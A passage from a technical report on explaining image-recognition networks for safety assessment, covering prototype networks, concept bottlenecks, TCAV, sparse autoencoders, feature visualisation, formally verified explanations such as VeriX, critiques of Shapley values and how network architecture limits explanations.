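and the scores of the wrong classes rise by at most the same amount. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. An image is safe if its top two scores are at least 2Δ apart. With ten prototypes per class, 2Δ is about 13.9 or more for every δ. Images with a smaller margin have no guarantee, so a developer should also measure accuracy before and after projection.

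Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%, and the plain networks' from 74.6% to 82.3%. Two of the six gained accuracy with prototypes, and the largest loss was 3.5 percentage points. On uncropped photographs, three versions scored 72.7% to 75.7%. This difference is relevant to driving, because camera frames are not cropped to the pedestrian before they reach the detector.

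### When the network's idea of similarity differs from ours

"This patch looks like that prototype" is an explanation only if the two look alike to a person, and for the same reason. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this on ProtoPNets trained with the same bird photographs.

In their first experiment, they took a photograph in which the network had correctly matched the bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then searched for faint noise, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. In the printed examples, the altered photographs look unchanged and the network still names the right species, but it now matches the head prototype to the stomach with a very high score.

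They tested this on 200 correctly classified photographs and counted a success if they could move any of the five best-matching prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another.

As with the manipulated saliency maps, these images came from a deliberate search. The second experiment is more worrying for a safety case because it requires no attack. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, leaving artefacts that people barely notice. The trained networks scored 80% to 82% on test images with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% on the uncompressed test images.

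The networks had learned to use the artefacts, a spurious feature. Nothing in the explanations indicated this. They showed patches of birds next to similar patches of birds, and an assessor would probably have approved them. A developer could create the same problem by photographing pedestrians with one camera and empty roads with another.

Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other. The remedy for JPEG artefacts, compressing training images of all species at random, had much less effect on accuracy, which was between 74% and 78% on both test sets. It also made the similarity scores less erratic, although some of the problem remained.

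Engineers can also test what a similarity score depends on. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) change an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and measure how much the score for each prototype changes. If changing the hue lowers the score most, the engineer can add "mainly because of its colour" to the explanation. The method would have exposed the JPEG artefacts only if someone had thought to add compression to the list of changes.

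### Does the highlighted patch matter?

ProtoPNet's comparison is a step in its computation, so it is a built-in explanation. The picture shown to a person is a less direct one. Software enlarges the 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. This assumes that each cell describes the pixels at the same position in the photograph. But convolutions mix information from neighbouring positions, and after dozens of layers a single cell may depend on the whole image.

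In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested these pictures by deleting marked pixels, up to 2% of the image, and measuring how much of the similarity score remained. For ProtoTree, a successor to ProtoPNet that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, 98% remained on average, so the marked pixels hardly affected the score.

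They then replaced the enlarged map with two saliency methods that trace the similarity score back through the network. With SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, 91% of the score remained. With PRP, which uses rules to pass the score back layer by layer, 77% remained. Even PRP's top 2% of pixels therefore account for only part of a match. It took about 7% of the image to bring ProtoTree's score below a fifth of its original value.

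The choice of picture can reverse an assessor's conclusion. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of its marked pixels lay on the bird. With the original pictures, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background. With PRP, only one prototype (0.5%) did. An assessor who relied on the original pictures might have rejected a network for a fault it did not have. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work in which imprecise pictures hid a network's reliance on artefacts such as watermarks.

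In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) left the inside of the box unchanged and searched for changes outside it that would lower the match score. If the box contained the evidence for the match, the score would stay the same. For ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7% on average, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

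The repair adds two steps to training. The first covers random rectangles of some images with grey or noise. The second runs images through the network again with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and penalises any difference between the two maps of scores. This second step made training about 40% longer. The table gives the best version of each of four networks, including ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, and TesNet, which measures similarity by projection instead of distance.

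| Network | Fall in score, original | Fall in score, repaired | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

This is one of the more encouraging results in the field, because the repair does not reduce accuracy on unmodified images. It makes the boxes more accurate but does not solve the JPEG problem, since compression artefacts also lie inside the box. An assessor should ask for Sacha and colleagues' test in addition to the deletion test, and treat prototype pictures with the same suspicion as any other saliency map.

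### Prototypes in practice

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on prototype networks from 2019 to 2025. Forty-two concern images, and none addresses the problems that the review groups under safety and practical use, such as attacks, biased training data and the lack of suitable interfaces.

The review's closest examples to a safety application are medical. PIP-Net, a network that can abstain if no prototype matches well, learned to detect ankle fractures from X-rays, and some of its prototypes correspond to the types of fracture that doctors distinguish. On photographs of skin lesions, the same kind of network learned a prototype of coloured stickers that appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. This prototype was useful because a person could see at once that it showed a sticker rather than a lesion, though a faint artefact would stay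 hidden.

With a method called ProtoPDebug, a person marks unwanted prototypes and the developer retrains the network with a penalty for learning them again. Elhadri and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy if the network's useful features don't match human intuition.

Prototype networks of this kind have limitations that would directly affect a system like SMIRK. They don't count how often a prototype occurs or represent how the matched parts relate to each other, so a head, a torso and two legs scattered over a billboard could score as well as a person. They also run more slowly than ordinary networks. Their prototypes differ from one training run to the next, so a trace from a requirement to a particular prototype would have to be redone after every retraining.

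### Concepts as a step in the computation

A prototype has no name. Someone has to look at the patch and decide that it shows a leg. Koh and colleagues proposed a design in 2020, the concept bottleneck model, in which the names come first. The developer chooses a list of concepts and labels the training images with them. One part of the network, g, estimates the concepts c from the image x, and a second part, f, calculates the output from the concepts alone:

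c = g(x), y = f(c)

Koh and colleagues tried this on bird photographs and on knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs of arthritis that radiologists already look for.

Aviation offers a natural candidate. EASA lists a visual landing guidance system among the use cases for its guidance. Suppose a simplified version had to decide whether a runway is in view, and that it used three concepts. The numbers are invented:

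y = 2 · (edge lines) + 2 · (threshold markings) + 1 · (approach lights) − 3.2

The system reports a runway if y is above zero. For one image, the first part of the network estimates 0.9 for the edge lines, 0.2 for the threshold markings and 0.8 for the lights. This gives y = −0.2, and the system misses the runway. An investigator sees the threshold markings clearly in the image, changes 0.2 to 1 by hand and runs the second part again. This gives y = 1.4, and the system reports the runway.

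A doctor could make such corrections while using a medical device. A pilot on final approach could not, but an investigator can use the correction to locate the fault. In this case, the first part failed to recognise the threshold markings, and the second part worked. The developer can then test how often the first part misses these markings, for instance on wet runways. If the output had remained wrong after the investigator corrected every concept, the fault would have been in the formula or in the choice of concepts.

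This comes closer than any other explanation so far to providing the low-level requirements that deep networks lack. A developer can write a requirement for each concept, such as a maximum miss rate for threshold markings at a given distance, and test it separately. An assessor can also read the three weights. The tissue map in DeepMind's eye-disease system is similar, though it passes on a whole image instead of a few numbers.

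The argument depends on the concept values carrying only the information their names suggest. In 2021, Margeloiu et al. and Mahinpei et al. found that extra information can leak through them. The values can fall anywhere between yes and no. If the developer trains both parts together, the first part might give the edge lines a value of 0.90 at one airport and 0.95 at another. Both mean "edge lines visible" to a person, but the second part can use the difference to identify the airport. The network would then rely on the location while its explanation included only lines and lights.

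A developer can make leakage less likely by training the second part on the human labels, so that it never learns to use extra information encoded in the decimals. To check an existing network, an engineer can round each concept value to 0 or 1 and measure the accuracy again. A large drop suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as a value of 0.5 for markings half hidden by snow.

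A second gap is that changing the concept values doesn't show how the network estimated them. The first part of the network, which makes those estimates, is still a deep network. It might estimate "threshold markings" from the rubber marks that tyres leave beside them. The value labelled "threshold markings" would then usually be correct, but it would depend on the rubber marks.

Labelling is the most laborious part of using concepts. Ten concepts for 10,000 images require 100,000 labels, and experts may have to supply them. SMIRK's developers would have less of this work than most, because a simulator already has the positions of a pedestrian's head and legs and could produce such labels automatically.

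### Concepts found after training

Engineers can look for concepts in a network that is already trained. In *Network Analysis for Explanation*, Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017) did this with safety-critical systems such as automated driving in mind. They used CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer has 256 channels, each responding to one learned pattern.

One explanation method finds, for each class, the channels that most often respond strongly to that class's training images. A person looks at images that activate each channel and writes down what the images have in common. For a new image, software selects the channels that respond strongly to it and are typical of the predicted class, and prints their descriptions. The explanation for a picture of an ambulance included "rubber tires or heads of birds".

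Individual channels are hard to interpret because one channel can respond to several unrelated things, such as tyres and birds' heads, and an assessor can't trace a requirement to that combination. Kuwajima and Tanaka judged their explanations only by looking at examples, and did not switch off any channels to see whether the output depended on them.

Kim and colleagues proposed a more quantitative method, TCAV, in 2018. It looks for a direction in the activity of a whole layer instead of a single channel. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether "wet road" affects the pedestrian score. The engineer collects some images of wet roads and some random images, and records the activity a of one layer for each. A simple linear classifier then separates the two groups, and the direction v at right angles to its boundary points towards "wet road". The directional derivative gives the effect of a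 small step in that direction on the score h:

S = ∇h(a) · v

With two channels, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. S is positive, so a little more "wet road" would raise the pedestrian score for this image. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which S is positive.

A few dozen examples may be enough to define a concept, which requires far less labelling than a whole training set, and the result describes many images at once. However, the TCAV score counts only signs, so a derivative of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.14. It also shares the weakness of gradients where the network's output score is already at its maximum. If all the wet roads in the examples are also dark, v may point towards "dark" instead of "wet". The engineer should include dry roads at night among the comparison images, and repeat the procedure with random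 images in place of the concept examples to see what score arises by chance.

TCAV can find only concepts that somebody thought of testing. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first used widely on language models and have since applied to vision networks, produce a list without being given one. An autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reproduce the activity a of a layer by way of a longer list of features z:

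z = max(0, Ea + b), â = Dz + b′

minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

E and D are tables of weights, and b and b′ are offsets. The first term keeps the copy â close to the original. The second makes most features zero for any one image, so each feature has some chance of standing for one thing. "Tyre" and "bird's head" might share a channel in CaffeNet but have separate features in z, since each concept also involves other channels.

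A person still has to name the features, usually by looking at the images that activate them most. An engineer can then test a name by removing the feature from the network's activations and running the remaining layers. If removing "white stripes" stops the detector from finding pedestrians on crossings, the feature matters to those detections.

For an assessor, the difference between a and â is as important as the features. Suppose the detector finds 95% of pedestrians normally but 88% when the engineer replaces a with the copy â. The listed features then don't account for everything the detector uses, and what they leave out could matter for safety. The list also depends on the length of z, λ and the random start of training. A developer who wants to cite a feature in a safety case should train several autoencoders and show that the feature appears in most of them.

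### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation needs no list of concepts or extra network. In its simplest form, it runs the whole data set through the network and shows the images that activate a chosen neuron or channel most strongly. Chen and colleagues did much the same with prototypes, looking for the image patches closest to each one. For one prototype, the closest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. When the closest patches came from several species, the prototype usually showed background, and they could remove that prototype.

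Software can also generate the image. It starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the activity aᵢ of neuron i, with a penalty R for images that look unnatural:

x* = the image x that maximises aᵢ(x) − R(x)

Both forms, the images that activate a neuron most strongly and the image generated to do so, are among EASA's examples. They describe the whole network, but only at its extremes. Suppose a neuron's activity reaches 10 for pedestrians and 6 for traffic cones, and the detector reacts to anything above 5. The ten strongest images would all show pedestrians, and the generated image would probably resemble one too, so the assessor would not learn from them that the detector also reacts to cones. Showing examples from the whole range of activity above 5 would be better and take little extra work.

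Generated images can also misrepresent a network. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualisation produced arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the networks handled ordinary photographs. The trick resembles the one that fooled LIME and SHAP. It works because generated images differ from photographs, so a network can process the two along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues also found evidence that unaltered networks process generated images differently from natural ones. This finding is more serious for an honest developer because it suggests that a picture can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network.

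Real images avoid this problem. An assessor who receives a generated image should also ask for the real images that activate the neuron most strongly, and for a test that measures which outputs change when the engineer switches the neuron off.

### What an assessor could trace to a requirement

| Method | What a requirement could lead to | Labels needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | A patch of a named training image, with its weight in the score | Class labels only | The patch looks right, but the network matches something else in it |
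| Concept bottleneck | A named value with its own error rate | Every concept in every training image | The value carries hidden information or comes from the wrong pixels |
| TCAV | The direction of a concept's effect on a class | A set of examples per concept | The examples share another property |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature that an engineer can remove and test | Names for features after training | The features leave out part of the behaviour or vary between runs |
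| Feature visualisation | A picture of what activates one neuron | None, though a person must interpret the picture | Extreme or artificial images differ from ordinary ones |

The concept bottleneck gives the most useful trace, because an assessor can compare the value of a named concept with the truth. It is also the only one of these designs that requires the developer to specify in advance which properties should matter. This requirement suits runways, whose markings follow published rules, better than pedestrians, whose defining features nobody has fully listed.

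Prototypes are more practical where engineers can't write such a list, as with SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians irrespective of appearance. If its detector had used ten prototypes for "pedestrian", an assessor could have looked at all ten in a few minutes. Projection guarantees that each prototype comes from a training image, and so from one of the three figures in the training data. Ten patches of suits and casual clothes would have given the assessor a reason to ask for tests with a construction worker. The patches would not have shown how the detector would perform on those tests, since a prototype of a trouser leg might match work trousers well.

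## Can an explanation come with a proof?

Assessors must judge for themselves how much weight to give saliency maps, prototypes and concept scores. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs and circuits, instead give explanations which state that the output cannot change as long as certain inputs keep their values. Such a statement is either true or false, and a computer can sometimes prove it.

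### Sets of features that force the output

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, developed a way to compute these explanations for any model that engineers can express as a set of constraints. Suppose the model f receives the input v. A set S of features is sufficient if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in S

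A sufficient set is an abductive explanation if it is also minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any feature is dropped from it.

An example is an alarm that has three smoke sensors, each on or off, and sounds when at least two are on. All three are on. Keeping sensors 1 and 2 on guarantees the alarm whatever sensor 3 does, and keeping only one of them on does not, so {1, 2} is an abductive explanation. So are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The alarm therefore has three equally correct explanations, and an investigator who received only {1, 2} might wrongly conclude that sensor 3 was unimportant.

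A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not something else?" with a minimal set of features that could change the output while all the others stayed fixed. Switching off one sensor leaves two on, so the alarm continues, but switching off any two stops it. The contrastive explanations are therefore the same three pairs.

This is a coincidence of the example. If sensors 1 and 2 are on and sensor 3 is off, the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}, while the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2}, because switching off either sensor stops the alarm.

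Every abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive one, since otherwise the output could change while the sufficient set stayed fixed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) states that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. An engineer who has all the explanations of one kind can therefore work out all those of the other.

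According to *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), computing an abductive explanation takes more calls to a solver than computing a contrastive one. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) adds that computing the contrastive explanations first is often a faster way to find the abductive explanation with the fewest features.

### How a verifier checks a set

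With three sensors, an engineer can list all eight combinations. With an image, nobody can, so engineers use a neural-network verifier, a program that reasons about a whole range of inputs at once. It describes each ReLU neuron, with weighted sum z and output y, by two linear cases:

either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0

The verifier then looks for an input that keeps the features in S fixed, satisfies all these constraints and gives a different output. S is sufficient if the verifier proves that no such input exists. Any such input it finds is a counterexample.

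*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes how current verifiers organise the search. The verifier first calculates bounds on each neuron's sum, z. If z must lie between 0.2 and 0.9, the neuron passes it on unchanged. If z could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, the neuron is ambiguous, and the verifier uses an approximation that covers both cases. If the right class still outscores every other class, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into z ≥ 0 and z < 0 and tries each half. Twenty ambiguous neurons can lead to about a million cases, so engineers set a time limit, after which the verifier returns "unknown".

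To find a minimal set, software starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. Take a small invented network that reports a pedestrian if its score is above zero:

f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₃ − 0.6

For the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 0.5. Each released feature may move by up to 0.2 in either direction.

| Features free to move | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|
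| x₃ | 0.3 | x₃ stays free |
| x₃ and x₂ | 0.1 | x₂ stays free |
| x₃, x₂ and x₁ | −0.1 | x₁ must be fixed |

The explanation is {x₁}. The order of the checks matters, because if the software had started with x₁ and ended with x₃, it would have found {x₃} instead. Features freed earlier also have to stay free during later checks. In the alarm example, each sensor passes the check on its own, but releasing two together can stop the alarm.

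### VeriX

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this procedure to images. Its guarantee holds when each released pixel changes by at most ε, a fraction of the full brightness range. For a network that outputs a number instead of a class, the guarantee is that the output changes by at most a chosen amount δ.

VeriX starts by releasing the pixels to which the network's output is least sensitive, so that the important pixels are more likely to remain at the end. On handwritten digits, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. Each pixel in the explanation also comes with a counterexample, if the verifier finishes in time.

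| Images | Network | ε | Average explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 28 × 28 pixels | Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 5% | 181 of 784 pixels | 175 seconds |
| Traffic signs, 32 × 32 pixels | Two small convolutional layers and a layer of 20 neurons | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 pixels | 854 seconds |

The explanations of digits include black background pixels as well as the white strokes. This makes sense because extra strokes in the background could turn a "2" into a "0" or a "3".

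Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, an earlier method that selects image segments that are almost sufficient for the prediction, but without a proof. They placed each Anchors explanation over 1,000 other images. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. This is good evidence against trusting Anchors, but it does not show that VeriX would do better on the same test, because VeriX's proof covers changes of 5% or 0.5%, and replacing the background is a much larger change.

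Wu and colleagues use TaxiNet as their aviation example. In this task, a network estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes the picture, which software crops and reduces to 27 by 54 greyscale pixels. The network has two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 neurons. For one image, it estimated 3.91 m when the true distance was 3.94 m. The explanations mark the centre line and the more distant line, but also an area at the bottom of some pictures where there is no line. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to check that the line is absent there.

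An assessor could learn from this, because a requirement that mentioned only visible lines would have missed that area. But the proof does not support Wu and colleagues' inference, made with ε at 5%, that modest brightness changes caused by weather would not compromise taxiing. The proof holds the pixels in the explanation fixed, and a change in the weather would alter those pixels too.

### The case against Shapley scores

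Marques-Silva and his co-authors have used abductive explanations to criticise SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which features could be added. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that these are exactly the features that appear in at least one contrastive explanation. An irrelevant feature therefore belongs to no minimal set of features that forces the output, and to no minimal set that can change it.

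Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two binary features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone forces the output to be 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. SHAP starts from the average output, 0.75. If x₁ is fixed first, the expected output rises by 0.25 to 1. If x₂ is fixed first, the expected output rises to 1.25, and fixing x₁ then lowers it by 0.25. Averaged over both orders, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 0.25. An assessor who used these scores to decide what to test would start with the wrong feature.

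Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones even when they are calculated exactly, so a better approximation would not help. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) first described such misrankings, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that these misrankings can occur in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

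The examples could be criticized as artificial. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates this objection, and also the objection that Shapley values can be defined in other ways. Létoffé and colleagues have since built continuous examples, which are closer to how networks behave, but these also have only two features. The examples prove that misranking is possible but don't show how often it happens in trained networks.

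Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence of SHAP, which is that it has contributed to scientific discoveries and that the original paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. This is fair, since an assessor can't approve a component because an explanation method is popular.

A better defence is that SHAP is meant to divide the difference between the output and the average output, here 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, among the features, and learning the value of x₂ does raise the expected output. The scores are correct for that purpose. They mislead when someone reads them as a list of the features that force the output, which a safety argument often needs.

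Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but giving a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In the example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the alarm example, each sensor gets one third.

Létoffé and colleagues compared this score with ordinary SHAP on ten tabular data sets and on handwritten digits, measuring agreement between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across the tabular data sets and was close to 0 for the digits. They conclude that the two scores are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the data sets with the highest agreement. For complex models, their software checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so the new scores do not come with a proof about the whole network.

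### How far the proofs reach

Checking one set of pixels in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so in practice the worst cases take exponentially longer as the network grows. VeriX runs one such check per pixel. A 640-by-480 camera image therefore takes 307,200 checks, or about three and a half days at one second each. Engineers could check blocks of pixels together to reduce the number of checks, but the explanation would be coarser.

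Proving explanations correct is difficult even for small networks. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) reports a test of VeriX on larger images that used a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to reduce the number of timeouts.

Researchers have made the search faster in several ways. VeriX+, from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tests batches of pixels and produces smaller explanations in less time. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and refines it when the proof fails.

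De Palma and colleagues scaled up to a seven-layer network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons. Standard explanations for digits took four hours per image and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no counterexamples, so all of those pixels were included because their checks timed out. De Palma and colleagues call this kind of explanation too large to be meaningful.

They therefore separate pixels with a counterexample from pixels for which the verifier could not decide. For the same network, this took 74 minutes per image and gave 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 undecided pixels, averaged over only three images. The pixels with a counterexample are more useful to an assessor, because each comes with an altered image that changes the output.

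*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), from a collaboration that includes Airbus, uses approximate bounds to release many pixels at once. The team tested a network with two residual blocks, which contain skip connections, on 32-by-32-pixel photographs of everyday objects. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search released 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, in about 32 minutes per image, and the complete procedure is reported to have released 241. The explanations therefore covered 54% to 76% of the picture, even though ε was below 1%.

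A person can do little with an explanation that includes most of an image. *EXP-CAM* (2025) finds that abductive explanations for images of digits typically cover large connected regions, and presents a rival method that keeps only 1–2% of the pixels. But that method chooses its pixels by minimising a weighted loss, which does not prove that the output would stay the same whatever values the other pixels took.

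The choice of ε also affects the size of the explanation. For one digit, Wu and colleagues could release every pixel at ε = 1%, which left the explanation empty. That is a good sign for the network's robustness, but an assessor can't learn from an empty explanation what the network uses. A large ε keeps more pixels in the explanation and makes the proof harder.

Finally, the released features may vary in combinations that never occur in reality. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring the constraints between features can produce a very large number of redundant explanations. For instance, an aircraft's speed and altitude limit each other, so if a developer omits this constraint, the verifier has to consider flights that cannot happen.

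### What an assessor would gain

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes these guarantees as well suited to aerospace applications that require formal certification. This is plausible for a network as small as TaxiNet's. The assessor would not need a deletion test to check whether the explanation is faithful, because the proof establishes what the network does for every permitted change to the released pixels. The developer could also rerun the proof after retraining, with the same ε and pass mark.

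The assessor may not need a minimal set. In the crossing example, the developer claimed that the detector responded to the pedestrian and not to the markings. An engineer could let only the pixels on the white stripes vary and use the verifier to check whether any change to them within ε could make the detector miss the person. This takes one check per image instead of one per pixel. If the verifier found that no change could, the result would cover every pattern of changes within that limit, including patterns nobody thought to test.

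However, ε would have to be as large as the difference in brightness between white paint and asphalt, perhaps 50%, for the proof to cover replacing the paint with asphalt. At 5%, the proof would cover only slightly dirtier or brighter stripes. Any counterexample found might be a speckled pattern that no camera would record, so the developer and the assessor should agree beforehand on which changes count.

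A proved explanation is still local, covering only one image and all its permitted variations. If engineers round the weights to fit the aircraft's hardware, they also need to run the verifier on the rounded weights or prove separately that the rounding cannot change the output.

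## How does the choice of architecture limit or enable explanations?

VeriX can prove explanations for a network as small as TaxiNet's but not for a large one, and engineers choose a network's size before they train it. Other kinds of explanation depend on early decisions too, such as how the last layers combine their inputs, which sensors the network uses and which chip will run it. If an assessor asks for an explanation that the design rules out, the developer may have to retrain the network and repeat its tests.

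### Convolutional networks

Whether a developer can use class activation maps, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, depends on the layers at the end of the network. Like Grad-CAM, these maps start from the grids A¹, A² and so on that the last convolutional layer produces. Some networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each grid with its average over all Z positions. A linear layer multiplies the averages by weights and adds them up to get the class score y. Since averaging and weighting are both sums, their order doesn't matter:

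y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢ Aᵏᵢ = (1/Z) Σᵢ [Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢ]

The expression in square brackets is the map's value at position i. The average of the map equals the score, apart from a constant offset, so the developer can account exactly for the network's last step without calculating gradients.

This doesn't work if the grids pass through further layers with ReLUs before the score is computed. Zhou and colleagues replaced such layers with pooling in several existing networks, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Grad-CAM avoids this redesign by using gradients in place of the weights wₖ, but its values don't add up to the score.

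Both methods have the resolution of the layer they use. A standard classifier reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 16 pixels wide is just over one cell tall and half a cell wide. The software enlarges and smooths the map into a soft patch over the person, but that patch is computed from only a few numbers, which can't show whether the network used the legs or the shadow beside them.

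| Grid | Size of a cell | Cells spanned by a 40-pixel pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 32 pixels | 1.25 |
| 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 2.5 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 5 |

Coarse cells also make some tests unreliable. In the crossing example, the developer measured how much of the attribution fell outside the pedestrian's outline. The pedestrian covers 640 pixels but touches at least two cells, which together cover 2,048 pixels. Even if all the attribution fell in those two cells, about 69% of it would lie outside the outline.

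An engineer can apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer with a finer grid, but early layers respond to simpler patterns, such as edges. Grad-CAM gives each pattern one weight for the whole image, but a vertical edge may raise the pedestrian score on a leg and lower it on a lamp post. Doubling the input image's resolution avoids this problem, but it takes about four times as much computation.

### Transformers and attention

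A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and describes each patch by a list of numbers. In each attention layer, every patch then collects information from all the others:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

For each patch i, the attention weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and vⱼ is the information that patch j supplies. The weights look like a ready-made explanation because they seem to show how much each patch counted.

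A patch's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the value it supplies, so the weight alone can mislead. Suppose a patch of road has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, while a patch showing a pedestrian has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The road contributes 0.08 and the pedestrian 0.4. A picture of the attention weights would highlight the road, even though the pedestrian contributes five times as much.

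There are also many sets of weights. A common medium-sized transformer has 12 layers with 12 parallel sets each, and after the first layer every patch already contains information from the others. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines them all. For each layer, it averages the parallel sets into one table A and adds the identity matrix I, which represents the skip connection. It then multiplies the tables of all n layers:

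R = Ãₙ · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁, where Ã = ½A + ½I

Attention rollout leaves out the value vectors v and doesn't depend on the class, so it gives the same map for a pedestrian and a cyclist in the same image. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) compares explanation methods on images made of four photographs, each of a different class, and measures the share of the attribution for a class that falls on the photograph of that class. Rollout scores 25% on average, the same as a uniform map.

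Researchers in language processing have argued about whether attention explains anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradients, and that they could replace the weights for a given text with very different ones while the output stayed almost the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other weights, so swapping them for a single text doesn't produce a network that training could have found. They also tried training whole networks to have different attention but similar outputs, which worked much better on some data sets than on others.

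Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what "explanation" means. A safety case needs faithful explanations, so the developer would have to show that the weights identify what the output depended on. Neither paper gives an assessor a reason to assume this for a new network.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a method better suited to transformers in 2021. It starts from the score of one class and passes relevance back through the layers. For each attention weight, it multiplies this relevance by the gradient of the class score, keeps the positive products and averages them over the parallel sets. It then combines the layers much as rollout does. Because the method starts from a single class, the pedestrian and the cyclist get different maps. It did better than rollout in their deletion tests, but it needs a backward pass and, like Grad-CAM,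 leaves blank the patches that lowered the score. Its maps are also still limited by patch size, and a pedestrian 40 pixels tall spans only two and a half patches.

### Detectors, combined sensors and memory

A classifier gives one score per class, so it is clear what to explain. This is less clear for a detector, which gives thousands of scores. YOLOv5s, the detector in SMIRK, scores 25,200 candidate boxes at its usual image size of 640 by 640 pixels. Software then discards boxes with low scores and, where several overlap, keeps the one with the highest score.

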